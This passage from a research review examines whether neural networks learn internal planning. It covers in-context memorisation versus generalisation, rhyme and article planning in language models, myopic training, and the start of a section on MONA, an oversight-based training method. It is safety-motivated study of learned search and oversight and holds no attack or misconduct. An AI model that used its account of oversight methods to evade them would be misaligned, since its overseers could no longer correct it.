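A network can solve this in two ways. The memorising solution stores every task in the pool, checks how well each one fits the examples, and averages them with much more weight on those that fit best. It is the best possible method for tasks in the pool. The general solution, called ridge regression, calculates the weights from the examples alone:

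*w* = (*XᵀX* + *σ²I*)⁻¹*Xᵀy*

Here *X* and *y* contain the examples' inputs and outputs, *σ²* is the variance of the noise (0.25 in the main experiments), and *I* is the identity matrix. This method is best when tasks are drawn from the whole range of possibilities.

Suppose that *x* and *w* are single numbers and the pool contains only *w* = 2 and *w* = 5. The prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 3 and an input of 2 gives 6, so the true weight is probably close to 3. Asked about an input of 3, the memorising solution answers 6, because 2 is the stored weight that fits best. Ridge regression answers about 8.6. (It falls slightly short of 9 because it assumes that small weights are more common.)

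The main network, which had eight layers, behaved like the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks when the pool held up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks. With more tasks, its answers gradually approached ridge regression. To test whether there was a real switch, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more examples of each task. The extra training moved it toward memorising when there were 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768), the network moved toward ridge regression instead, even though memorising would have given better scores in training, so they put the threshold between these two numbers. A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵ (2,900) tasks.

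The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the task. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. Making the small network wider or deeper raised it, but widening the main network had no effect. In a larger network, the threshold roughly doubled each time the length of *w* doubled, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length, so a network can learn the general method from a tiny sample of them.

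### Why the switch happens

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that how fast a network learns can matter more than whether it has room to store every task. Their prompts show 100 items with labels, followed by one of the same items without its label. A network can either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. Small transformers switched from recalling to copying when training included about 10,000 different items. Near that number, networks that differed only in their random starting points did one or the other, with few in between.

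Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a simplified network in which one part memorises and another copies. The copying part learns at a rate proportional to *c/N*, where *N* is the number of items in the prompt and *c* is the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. As memorising improves, *c* shrinks and the copying part has less error to learn from. If the training set has few distinct items, memorising finishes first and copying never develops, but if it has many, copying suddenly appears while memorising is still incomplete.

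Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. In their model, a network favours memorising when this quantity is positive:

*γn*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Δ*L* is how much better memorising fits the training tasks, *n* is the number of training steps, and Δ*K* is a penalty for the extra complexity of storing every task. The constants *γ* and *α* describe how quickly the network learns. More tasks increase the penalty, while more training gives more weight to the better fit. After fitting three constants, the researchers could predict almost exactly how transformers would divide their answers between the two solutions in three problems, including regression. These results support one premise of the compression argument for search, that training favours short solutions, though only for small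 networks and simple problems. Wider networks memorised more, as if the complexity penalty were smaller for them.

The two regression studies reached different results for very large pools of tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that when the pool was above the threshold, extra training moved the network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks move slowly back toward memorising even with many tasks, although they acknowledge that the return could take forever if the memorising and general solutions give nearly the same answers.

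*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes two separate thresholds, one set by speed and the other by capacity. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, systems that jump between states with fixed probabilities, and found two circuits. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and reads off what came next. The memorising circuit averages information over the whole prompt to identify which training chain produced it, then retrieves that chain's probabilities. When the researchers patched in the averaged information from another chain, the network predicted the next state using that chain's probabilities.

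The lower threshold was about 94 chains. Below it, the memorising circuit formed first and the general one never developed. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity raised it about tenfold, which is good evidence that relative speed sets the lower threshold. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks learned the general method first but later replaced it with memorising. Above 7,000, they kept the general method, apparently because they lacked the capacity to memorise the chains. The upper threshold is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long the replacement took.

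A network can also have both methods at once. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on problems such as predicting the rolls of biased dice. On familiar dice, the networks combined stored representations of the dice from training. On unfamiliar dice, they used activations in nearly independent directions, which appeared only when training was varied enough. Tests on familiar tasks alone could therefore miss the general method.

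### How far the analogy with planning goes

These experiments show that more varied training examples can make a network replace stored answers with a general procedure, sometimes abruptly. But none of these procedures involves planning. Ridge regression finds the best weights by a direct calculation that doesn't take future steps into account. The Markov chain circuit predicts the next state but doesn't choose anything to bring about a later result. More variety favours a procedure that works on new examples, and whether that procedure involves planning depends on what the task requires.

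Games also allow more kinds of solution than regression does. In regression, the two solutions account for most of what the networks do, and Raventós and colleagues found that a smoothed version of memorising could not match their network on new tasks. A Sokoban or chess network can learn heuristics that each cover thousands of positions. As the variety of levels grows, it might keep adding heuristics for a long time before planning becomes worthwhile, or it might mix heuristics with planning. The shift to planning could then be much more gradual than the change seen in regression.

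The thresholds do not carry over to other tasks. They range from 94 to more than 16,000 in these small problems and depend on the network and how long it trains. The effect of network size is also unclear, since larger regression networks memorised more but the larger Sokoban network generalised better, possibly because it gained mostly computation, which helps with working out an answer, and relatively little storage.

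### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied layouts, goals, horizon and reversibility separately and tested for internal plans at each setting, though several have done part of this.

*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) compared networks trained on 128 maze layouts with networks trained on 32,000, keeping the total at 320 million video frames. These networks predict what a moving agent will see, so the study is about world models and did not look for plans.

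*Internalized Experience* (2026) compared language models trained on planning problems of depths 2, 4 and 6 with models trained only on depth 6. The models trained on the mixture scored higher in ten of 13 domains. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, they scored 77%, and the depth-6 models scored 35%. But the test also included all three depths, which favours the mixture, and the scores don't measure how the models found their answers.

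*When to Plan* (2026) is relevant to reversibility. Its agent learned when to react at once and when to use a planner that the researchers had built in. The agent's performance suggests that it learned to avoid quick reactions where a mistake would cause failure. This shows when planning is useful, but not whether a network would develop a planner by itself.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) is the closest study in method. The researchers examined a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan and found an internal map and a "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination. When they steered the compass, the taxi followed the new direction for 12 moves, typically to within about 18 degrees. Without the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The compass is a heuristic, much like the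 rule that turned the robot toward its charger, so the study shows a detailed world model but not that the network uses it to plan. Beckmann and colleagues also turned their tests into measures for comparing models with different training data. The missing experiment would need similar measures for plans.

That experiment could start with Sokoban and the DRC, since Bush and colleagues have already found out what its plans look like. Researchers would train the same network for the same number of steps and change one feature of the normal game at a time:

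- the number of layouts, from 900,000 down to 10,000, 1,000 or 100;
- the goals, by adding instructions that assign each box to a particular target;
- the horizon, by using levels with solutions of about 15 or 5 moves instead of 30;
- reversibility, by letting the player pull boxes as well as push them.

Changing only one feature would take some care. A player who can pull boxes will often finish sooner, which also shortens the horizon, and longer solutions add variety because they pass through more positions. The researchers would have to select levels that match in every other respect and make sure that each network plays its own training levels well, perhaps by training it to imitate an expert, as Guez and colleagues did in a side experiment.

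At each setting, researchers would repeat the probing, thinking-step and steering tests, and give most weight to steering. They should test on both familiar and new levels, in case the network relies on memory for one and planning for the other. They should also train several networks at each setting from different random starting points. If only half the networks plan, an average would wrongly suggest that they all plan a little. If the researchers find no plan, they should try other probes too, since a network that solves five-move levels might store its plans differently.

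Changing one feature at a time could still miss effects that depend on a combination of features. Hubinger and colleagues' single long maze, for example, combines a lack of variety with a long solution. With five starting points per setting, changing one feature at a time requires training 40 networks, while testing every combination requires 240. Training 240 is realistic because the DRC is small.

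The analysis would take more work, and AI agents could do some of it. Du and Chung's agents did well when they were given a trained Sokoban agent, but they recovered only 41.9% of the known findings on a different problem where they had to train the networks themselves. They were also weak at interventions, so people would probably still have to design and check the steering tests.

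## Do language models plan the words they are about to write?

The networks discussed so far each learned one game or one kind of puzzle, whereas language models learn to predict the next word in text on almost any subject. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and makes a new pass through its layers for each one. This procedure doesn't require the model to choose a word in advance, although some words are easier to predict if the model has already predicted a later one.

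A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise, adding one sensible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, but then there might be no rhyming word that fits. Or it could plan, choosing the rhyming word first and writing a line that leads to it.

Planning of this kind has two parts. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the model chooses the words in between so that they lead to the intended one. Hanna and Ameisen's example of Austin, the capital of Texas, could involve forward planning but not backward planning. Backward planning always involves look-ahead, because a future word helps determine the present one. It counts as full internal planning only if the model also assesses the future word in some way, which is harder to show.

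### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised the second line.

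The researchers trained a second network to re-express Haiku's activations as 30 million features. Most were inactive at any given moment, and many were tied to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

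Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. Injecting a feature found in a different poem made it end with "green", which doesn't rhyme. When the researchers tried this intervention at each position in turn, it had an effect only at the line break.

The rest of the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had made the word "like" more probable, through features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different phrase that suited "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, Haiku had originally followed a first line ending in "light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If the injection had only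 swapped the last word, the rest of the line would have stayed the same.

This is good evidence of forward and backward planning, at least in some poems. Injecting a word shows that a representation at the line break can control the line, but not how often this happens in normal writing. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their tools may have missed the features, or Haiku may have written the line without planning ahead. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

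Haiku's two candidate endings are the closest thing to search in these experiments. It represented both at once, and when the researchers removed one, it used the other. But they didn't show how Haiku selects between candidates. It may simply use the one more strongly associated with carrots and hunger, without working out a line for either.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried the same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions of the description back into activations,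 and steered Opus with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", though some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The researchers acknowledge that the steering may have partly worked by making "mouse" more likely in general, because the edited description contained that word. The result suggests that Haiku isn't the only model that behaves this way, but it comes from a single couplet.

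### "An" before "accountant"

A plan can also be much shorter than a line of verse. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it has to write "an" before the word that makes "an" correct.

Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the right article was "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. That requires no look-ahead, because a model that always wrote "a", the more common article, would get these cases right. When the right article was "an", the two smallest models never chose it, the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

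The smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a similar test, a model had to continue a sentence in which there were five dogs and four went away. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained, which was the information they needed to plan the verb, but they still wrote "are" before "1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models that succeeded were using the later noun. They looked for features that represented it at the point where the models had to choose between "a" and "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences the models had got wrong, including for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. So the models use the later noun mainly when their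 usual article, "a", would be wrong.

There are simpler explanations for this result. A feature for "accountant" might resemble the model's internal code for "an" and so promote it directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while holding all the others fixed, and the boost then hurt as often as it helped. The effect must therefore pass largely through other features, probably the ones they found that deal with the choice between "a" and "an". Alternatively, the model might store "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word. But they found the same pattern for "is 1", where this explanation is less plausible. Their results for the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were weaker.

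Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found more evidence of planning using a different test. They asked 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions whose answers were nouns. At the question mark, they steered each model toward a different noun, for example from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, this made "an" less common and "a" more common before the model wrote the noun.

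This result can be consistent with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because the tests measure different things. Steering supplies a strong signal about the coming noun and tests whether the article changes in response. Hanna and Ameisen's basic test requires the model to produce a strong enough signal by itself. They found that middle-sized models had far fewer active planning features in failed cases than in successful ones, and that the smallest models seldom had any. A small model might therefore have some connection from nouns to articles but rarely activate it strongly enough to overcome its tendency to write "a".

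### Where is the rhyme?

Couplets are harder to interpret because the first line already determines the rhyme. A model that doesn't plan would attend to the end of that line when it reached the rhyming word. Altering the representation of the line's last word should therefore change the rhyme whether or not the model plans.

Intervening at the line break is more informative. The line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved or computed any rhyme information found there.

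Maar and colleagues compared two positions in a couplet: the last word of the first line and the line break. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ain", and subtracted the average for lines with another, such as "-ick". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one of the two positions in a new couplet. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models.

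Ma and Rui made a similar comparison in their patching experiment, which covered 14 models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or in "fear". They patched every layer at a single position and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. These are the results for four of the larger models:

| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the line break |
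|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from only 100 lines, from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast at the line break is far too large to be chance. When Ma and Rui patched one layer of Gemma-3-27B at a time, patching the best layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time, ranging from 40% to 90% across the pairs. Patching the last word worked in the early layers, but around layer 30 it stopped working and patching the line break began to work.

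Five attention heads account for most of this transfer. When Ma and Rui let the other couplet's rhyme reach the line break only through those heads, the rhyme still changed 57% of the time. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Llama-3.1-70B doesn't store a rhyme at the line break and use it, but Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, does. These results count against the idea that a model needs about 27 billion parameters to do this. How Google designed or trained the Gemma models may matter as much as their size.

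In very small models, the line break seems to have no influence on the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected the word "around" into Gemma 2 2B at the line break, the model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the poem's original rhyme.

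Jacopin had selected features by the words they directly promote. Such features might be good at making a model write a word immediately but poor at making it plan one. To avoid this, Jacopin replaced everything Gemma 2 2B stored at the line break with what it stored there for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the intervention.

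Jacopin's experiment also shows how a steering study can mislead. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 with steering, but many of those lines began with "around" and then repeated it or used other words with the same sound. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, the count was 20 without steering and 4 with it.

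### Does the rhyme shape the words before it?

A model that stores nothing useful at the line break could still plan. Halfway through the second line, it could look back at the end of the first and choose a phrase that leads to a rhyme. To detect this, researchers have to examine the words between the line break and the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each finished couplet, removed the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill the gap. Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme. If it still tends to supply a word with the original rhyme, the rest of the second line must have been leading toward that rhyme. All 23 models supplied such a word more often than chance.

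That alone is not conclusive, since a first line about weather may make "rain" a likely ending for the second even without planning. The steered couplets are more convincing, because the first lines stay the same and only the intended rhyme changes. One first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The model produced the new rhyme when steered about as often as it rhymed with the first line when not steered.

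Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for another. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This result is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines, then had the model complete each line while they steered it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered lines to lead up to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been easier to produce from them, but the model produced it about equally often from both sets of lines. When the model completed the steered lines without steering, it also used the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Apparently, many lines could have ended in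 either rhyme.

Maar and colleagues' test can detect much weaker backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and, in their main comparison, continued to steer, so the rhyme could influence the last word directly. Slight preparation in the preceding words might then make no visible difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only that preparation could favour the rhyme. Both results would make sense if open models prepare for the rhyme slightly but don't depend on that preparation.

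The two studies also largely agree about when the rhyme begins to matter. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the larger Qwen-3 models plan little at the start of the second line. Toward its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the earlier text. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end. One second line began "And stood for years, enduring". The model would normally have finished it with "every trick", but steering it toward "-ain" made "sun and rain" more likely. In four such couplets, setting the two heads' activations to their values under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect.

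So in these models, a plan often covers a closing phrase rather than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a few couplets, where a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they injected features like this into simple children's stories, larger models were better at building a suitable phrase around the word. But only a small share of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted to it.

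### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google had trained to follow instructions. It produced a good rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had planned the rhyme. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the last word. These features seemed to combine the sound of the rhyme with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both rhymed the couplet, so a reader could not tell from the poems alone that the models had used different methods.

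Nainani and colleagues used a demanding criterion for planning. A feature had to promote a particular later word, and suppressing that feature had to change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and prevent the later word from appearing. They tested 60 short programming problems that the model could solve and reached a verdict on only 24, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other cases were unclear, for example because the later word already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

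One problem was to sort a list of school subjects by their marks. Each entry contains a subject and a mark, in that order. Python counts from zero, so the mark is item 1, and the model wrote something like this:

```
sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

A feature promoting "1" already influenced the model's choice of a comma after `marks`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead and ended the function, producing a valid program that sorted by the wrong item. The comma makes sense only if a sorting rule will follow, so this looks like a short plan.

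But changing the comma would have removed the "1" anyway, because a program that closes the bracket has nowhere to put it. The evidence for planning here therefore depends largely on whether the feature really represents the later "1". Nainani and colleagues admit that some features met their criterion even though only one of the ten words each feature most promoted was related to the task. These features may have matched a later word by chance. The criterion can also miss real plans that affect only words after the next one, because it requires the next word to change. The count of 13 is best treated as a rough indication that the model uses both methods.

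Planning seems to make a problem harder for a weaker version of the same model. The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In some of its failures, it planned toward the wrong word. For example, one problem asked for the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The base model had features for the "2" in this formula, but also for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, the model produced the right formula. They conclude that instruction training improved the model's choice between plans rather than creating its ability to plan. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in models with instruction training.

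### Why the verdicts differ

Taken at face value, these studies contradict each other. Planning is either universal in models with at least a billion parameters, or absent from a model with 70 billion. Much of the conflict disappears once the criteria are set side by side:

| Study | Models | What would show planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break control the last word and the words before it | Planned words found in about half of poems |
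| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Editing a description of the line break changes the rhyme | Worked about half the time on one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | A representation of a later word causes that word and the words that lead to it | Grows with size for articles and verbs, little in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Steering at the end of the first line or question changes the later word and the words before it | Present in all, weaker in small models |
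| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Steering or patching the line break changes the rhyme | Not found |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a feature for a later word changes the next word and the path to the later one | Improvised the couplet, mixed results in code |

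Three groups of researchers could describe the same model differently and all be correct. Suppose a model starts the second line without having chosen an ending, then after five words uses the earlier word "brick" to choose the closing phrase "every trick". Maar and colleagues would count this as planning, because the rhyme influenced the word "every". Ma and Rui would not find a plan at the line break, since the model took the rhyme from "brick" itself. Hanna and Ameisen might find forward planning but miss backward planning if the line could easily have ended another way.

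The researchers also intervene in different ways. Patching uses activations that the model produced, so it tests information in a form the model can normally use. Steering and injection can push activations well beyond their usual range, which reveals weak connections but may also create effects that never occur in ordinary writing. The choice of features also matters. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes back to the line break, whereas Jacopin started from features that promote a word directly, which are more likely to act immediately.

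Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models, not from method. Hanna and Ameisen used the same test on five models from one family, and the larger models did better. Ma and Rui also used a single test, and Gemma-3-27B clearly differed from the rest. The contrast between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet is probably real too, because Jacopin's patching experiment supports the finding that Gemma-2-2B doesn't plan the rhyme at the line break.

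### Planning where the text requires it

Language models have very broad training, but they do not plan at every word. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict what a model would write later in ordinary text, and at a distance of eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word was also about eight tokens from the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better. The models represented a distant word in advance when the form of the text made that word important.

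The choice between "a" and "an" shows the same selectivity only one word ahead. A default article works for most nouns, and the coming noun influences the choice mainly where the default fails. Similarly, researchers found the chess network's clearest look-ahead in sacrifices, where rules of thumb would suggest the wrong move. How easily a model can recover from a poor choice may also matter. It can't delete an "a" once it has written it, but a line of verse can usually end in several ways, so a poor start to the line does less harm.

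Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal. A mechanism that works back from "accountant" to "an" doesn't help with rhymes, so training has to build a separate mechanism for each kind of case, starting with those that are common and contribute a lot to the model's errors. A small model may have room for the article mechanism but not the one for rhyming couplets. Maar and colleagues found some support for this account in Gemma2 9B, where the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions. If the account is right, a broadly trained model could plan in one kind of sentence and be unable to plan in another, because broad training doesn't produce a single general planner.

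Hubinger and colleagues left open whether extra capacity makes search more or less likely. Among the Qwen-3 models, larger ones planned more. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because planning takes a lot of capacity to implement, and models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their errors. That may be specific to language, where there are always more facts and phrases to learn first. A network trained on a single puzzle would run out of simpler improvements much sooner, which could explain why the small Sokoban network plans while language models hundreds of times larger fail to prepare for "an".

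There is less sign of plans that extend over a whole piece of reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, activations at the start of the reasoning were mostly poor predictors of how long it would be. They predicted length better in two tasks, but there the length of the reasoning followed the length of the input, so the model didn't need a plan for the prediction to work. The prediction failed in a task where the length depended on the path between two points in a graph. This is only indirect evidence against longer plans, because a model could have a plan without representing its length.

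These experiments varied the prompt and the size of the model, but not how narrow the model's training was. Every model had learned from broad collections of text. We can therefore infer little from a narrow prompt about what a narrowly trained model would do, which matters when developers use general models as components. Restricting the subject matter might not remove the shortest plans. A model trained only to complete sentences about people's jobs would have few topics and a single goal, but it would still have to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant".

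## Does limiting how far ahead training looks remove planning?

A task can take many steps even if training scores each step only by its immediate result. Suppose a robot needs twenty moves to reach its charger. Its developers could give every move some credit for the eventual arrival, or they could score each move only by what happens right away, such as whether the robot hit a wall. The route is the same either way, but the second method gives the robot no credit for setting up a later move.

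This suggests that myopic training, which corrects each step for its immediate result but not for its effect on later steps, could discourage planning without narrowing the task. Researchers have tried it on language models, where a step is one token, and on agents that learn from reward, where a step can be a whole document.

### How later words train earlier computations

Training a language model to predict the next token is not fully myopic, because it also shapes earlier computation to help with later predictions. A transformer computes activations at every token, and attention makes them available at later tokens. If the model makes a bad prediction at the tenth token, training traces the error back through everything that contributed to it, including the activations at the third token, and adjusts the weights to make those earlier activations more useful at the tenth.

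Suppose a model reads "48²" and then "=", and has to predict the next token each time. The first prediction is easy because an equals sign always follows the square. The second answer is 2304, which is hard to work out in the few layers available at "=". The model could calculate the square one position earlier and store it. Suppose this takes up some capacity, which raises the first error from 0 to 0.2, but lowers the second from 3 to 1. Ordinary training minimises the total error, which falls from 3 to 1.2, so it favours the early calculation. In myopic training, the second error can't change the computation at "48²". Only the increase from 0 to 0.2 counts there, so training removes the early calculation.

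If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the weights used at the two positions, the errors are *L*₁(*θ*₁) and *L*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). Ordinary training adjusts *θ*₁ according to

∂*L*₁/∂*θ*₁ + ∂*L*₂/∂*θ*₁

and myopic training drops the second term. (A real transformer uses the same weights at both positions, but training can still separate the two corrections.)

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this kind of preparation pre-caching, where the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with a later one. Their alternative explanation is breadcrumbs, where the model computes information because it helps now, and the same information happens to help later. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and most of the words after it. Either could explain why a probe can predict later words from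 earlier activations.

Pre-caching need not involve planning, since the stored square is an intermediate result, not a possible future step. But when a model chooses a later word in advance and this doesn't help with the next word, it is pre-caching, and myopic training should discourage it.

### How much do language models prepare?

Wu and colleagues first built a task that strongly rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number and a switch. It had to repeat the number if the switch was off, and add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers *x* if the switch was on. The transformer therefore never needed sin(10*x*) at the position where *x* appeared.

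With ordinary training, the transformer computed each sine in its first layer as the number arrived, and collected the previous ten in its second. When the switch was on 30% of the time, its scaled error was 0.0030. With myopic training the error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero, because the transformer had to compute ten sines at once in its last layer. That was too much for a network of its size. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and each sine had about a 90% chance of never being used.

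The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch, and its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that could not use earlier words had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text. Most of that benefit can therefore come from breadcrumbs.

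This comparison shows that a model can do well without pre-caching, but not whether the ordinary model did any. To check, the researchers trained another model to predict only the next word while reading earlier activations from the finished ordinary model. This model had no reason to compute anything for later words, and it reached a loss of 3.26. The ordinary model apparently gave up very little accuracy on the current word to improve its predictions of later ones.

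Wu and colleagues then gave Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters further training, either ordinary or myopic. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between the ordinary and myopic versions grew with size. This fits the finding that larger Qwen-3 models plan more. But all the Pythia models had started with ordinary training, so the larger ones may have had more pre-caching to lose and too little further training to learn a substitute.

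### What survives in a story-writing model

Model size can't be the only influence on the gap, because Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in much smaller models. They trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 8% to under 4%. The training data, number of layers and amount of training all differed from those in the GPT-2 experiment, and any of these differences could have contributed to the larger gap.

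Probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well after ordinary and myopic training. The exception among the features Rofin and colleagues examined was how far into the original story an extract came from, which ordinary models learned to represent partly because it helped with later predictions. Myopic training therefore seems to preserve simple syntax and to interfere more with information about the story as a whole.

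On some tasks, myopic training prevents learning entirely. Rofin and colleagues gave two-layer transformers a random sequence of tokens and trained them to then output the token that had most often followed "A". The natural solution is for the first layer to mark every position just after an "A", so that the second layer can count the tokens there. These marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't reward making them, and the myopic transformers never learned the task.

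Myopic training doesn't remove every computation that is useful only later, however, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a computation is immediately useful at some positions, the model may also carry it out at positions where it isn't useful yet. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They demonstrated it with sequences of ten random tokens followed by repetitions of the most common one. Knowing which token is the most common so far doesn't help predict the random tokens, but myopic transformers represented it better during the random part when they used the same weights for both parts than when they used separate weights.

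Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains why later tokens are predictable from a model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, they trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. Features that mostly affected later positions contributed less to these predictions than features with immediate effects. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for ordinary text. The result is weak evidence about rhymes or other special cases, because an average over ordinary text would hide them.

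### Judging an agent one step at a time

An agent that learns from reward normally gets credit for everything that follows an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that credit and have an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

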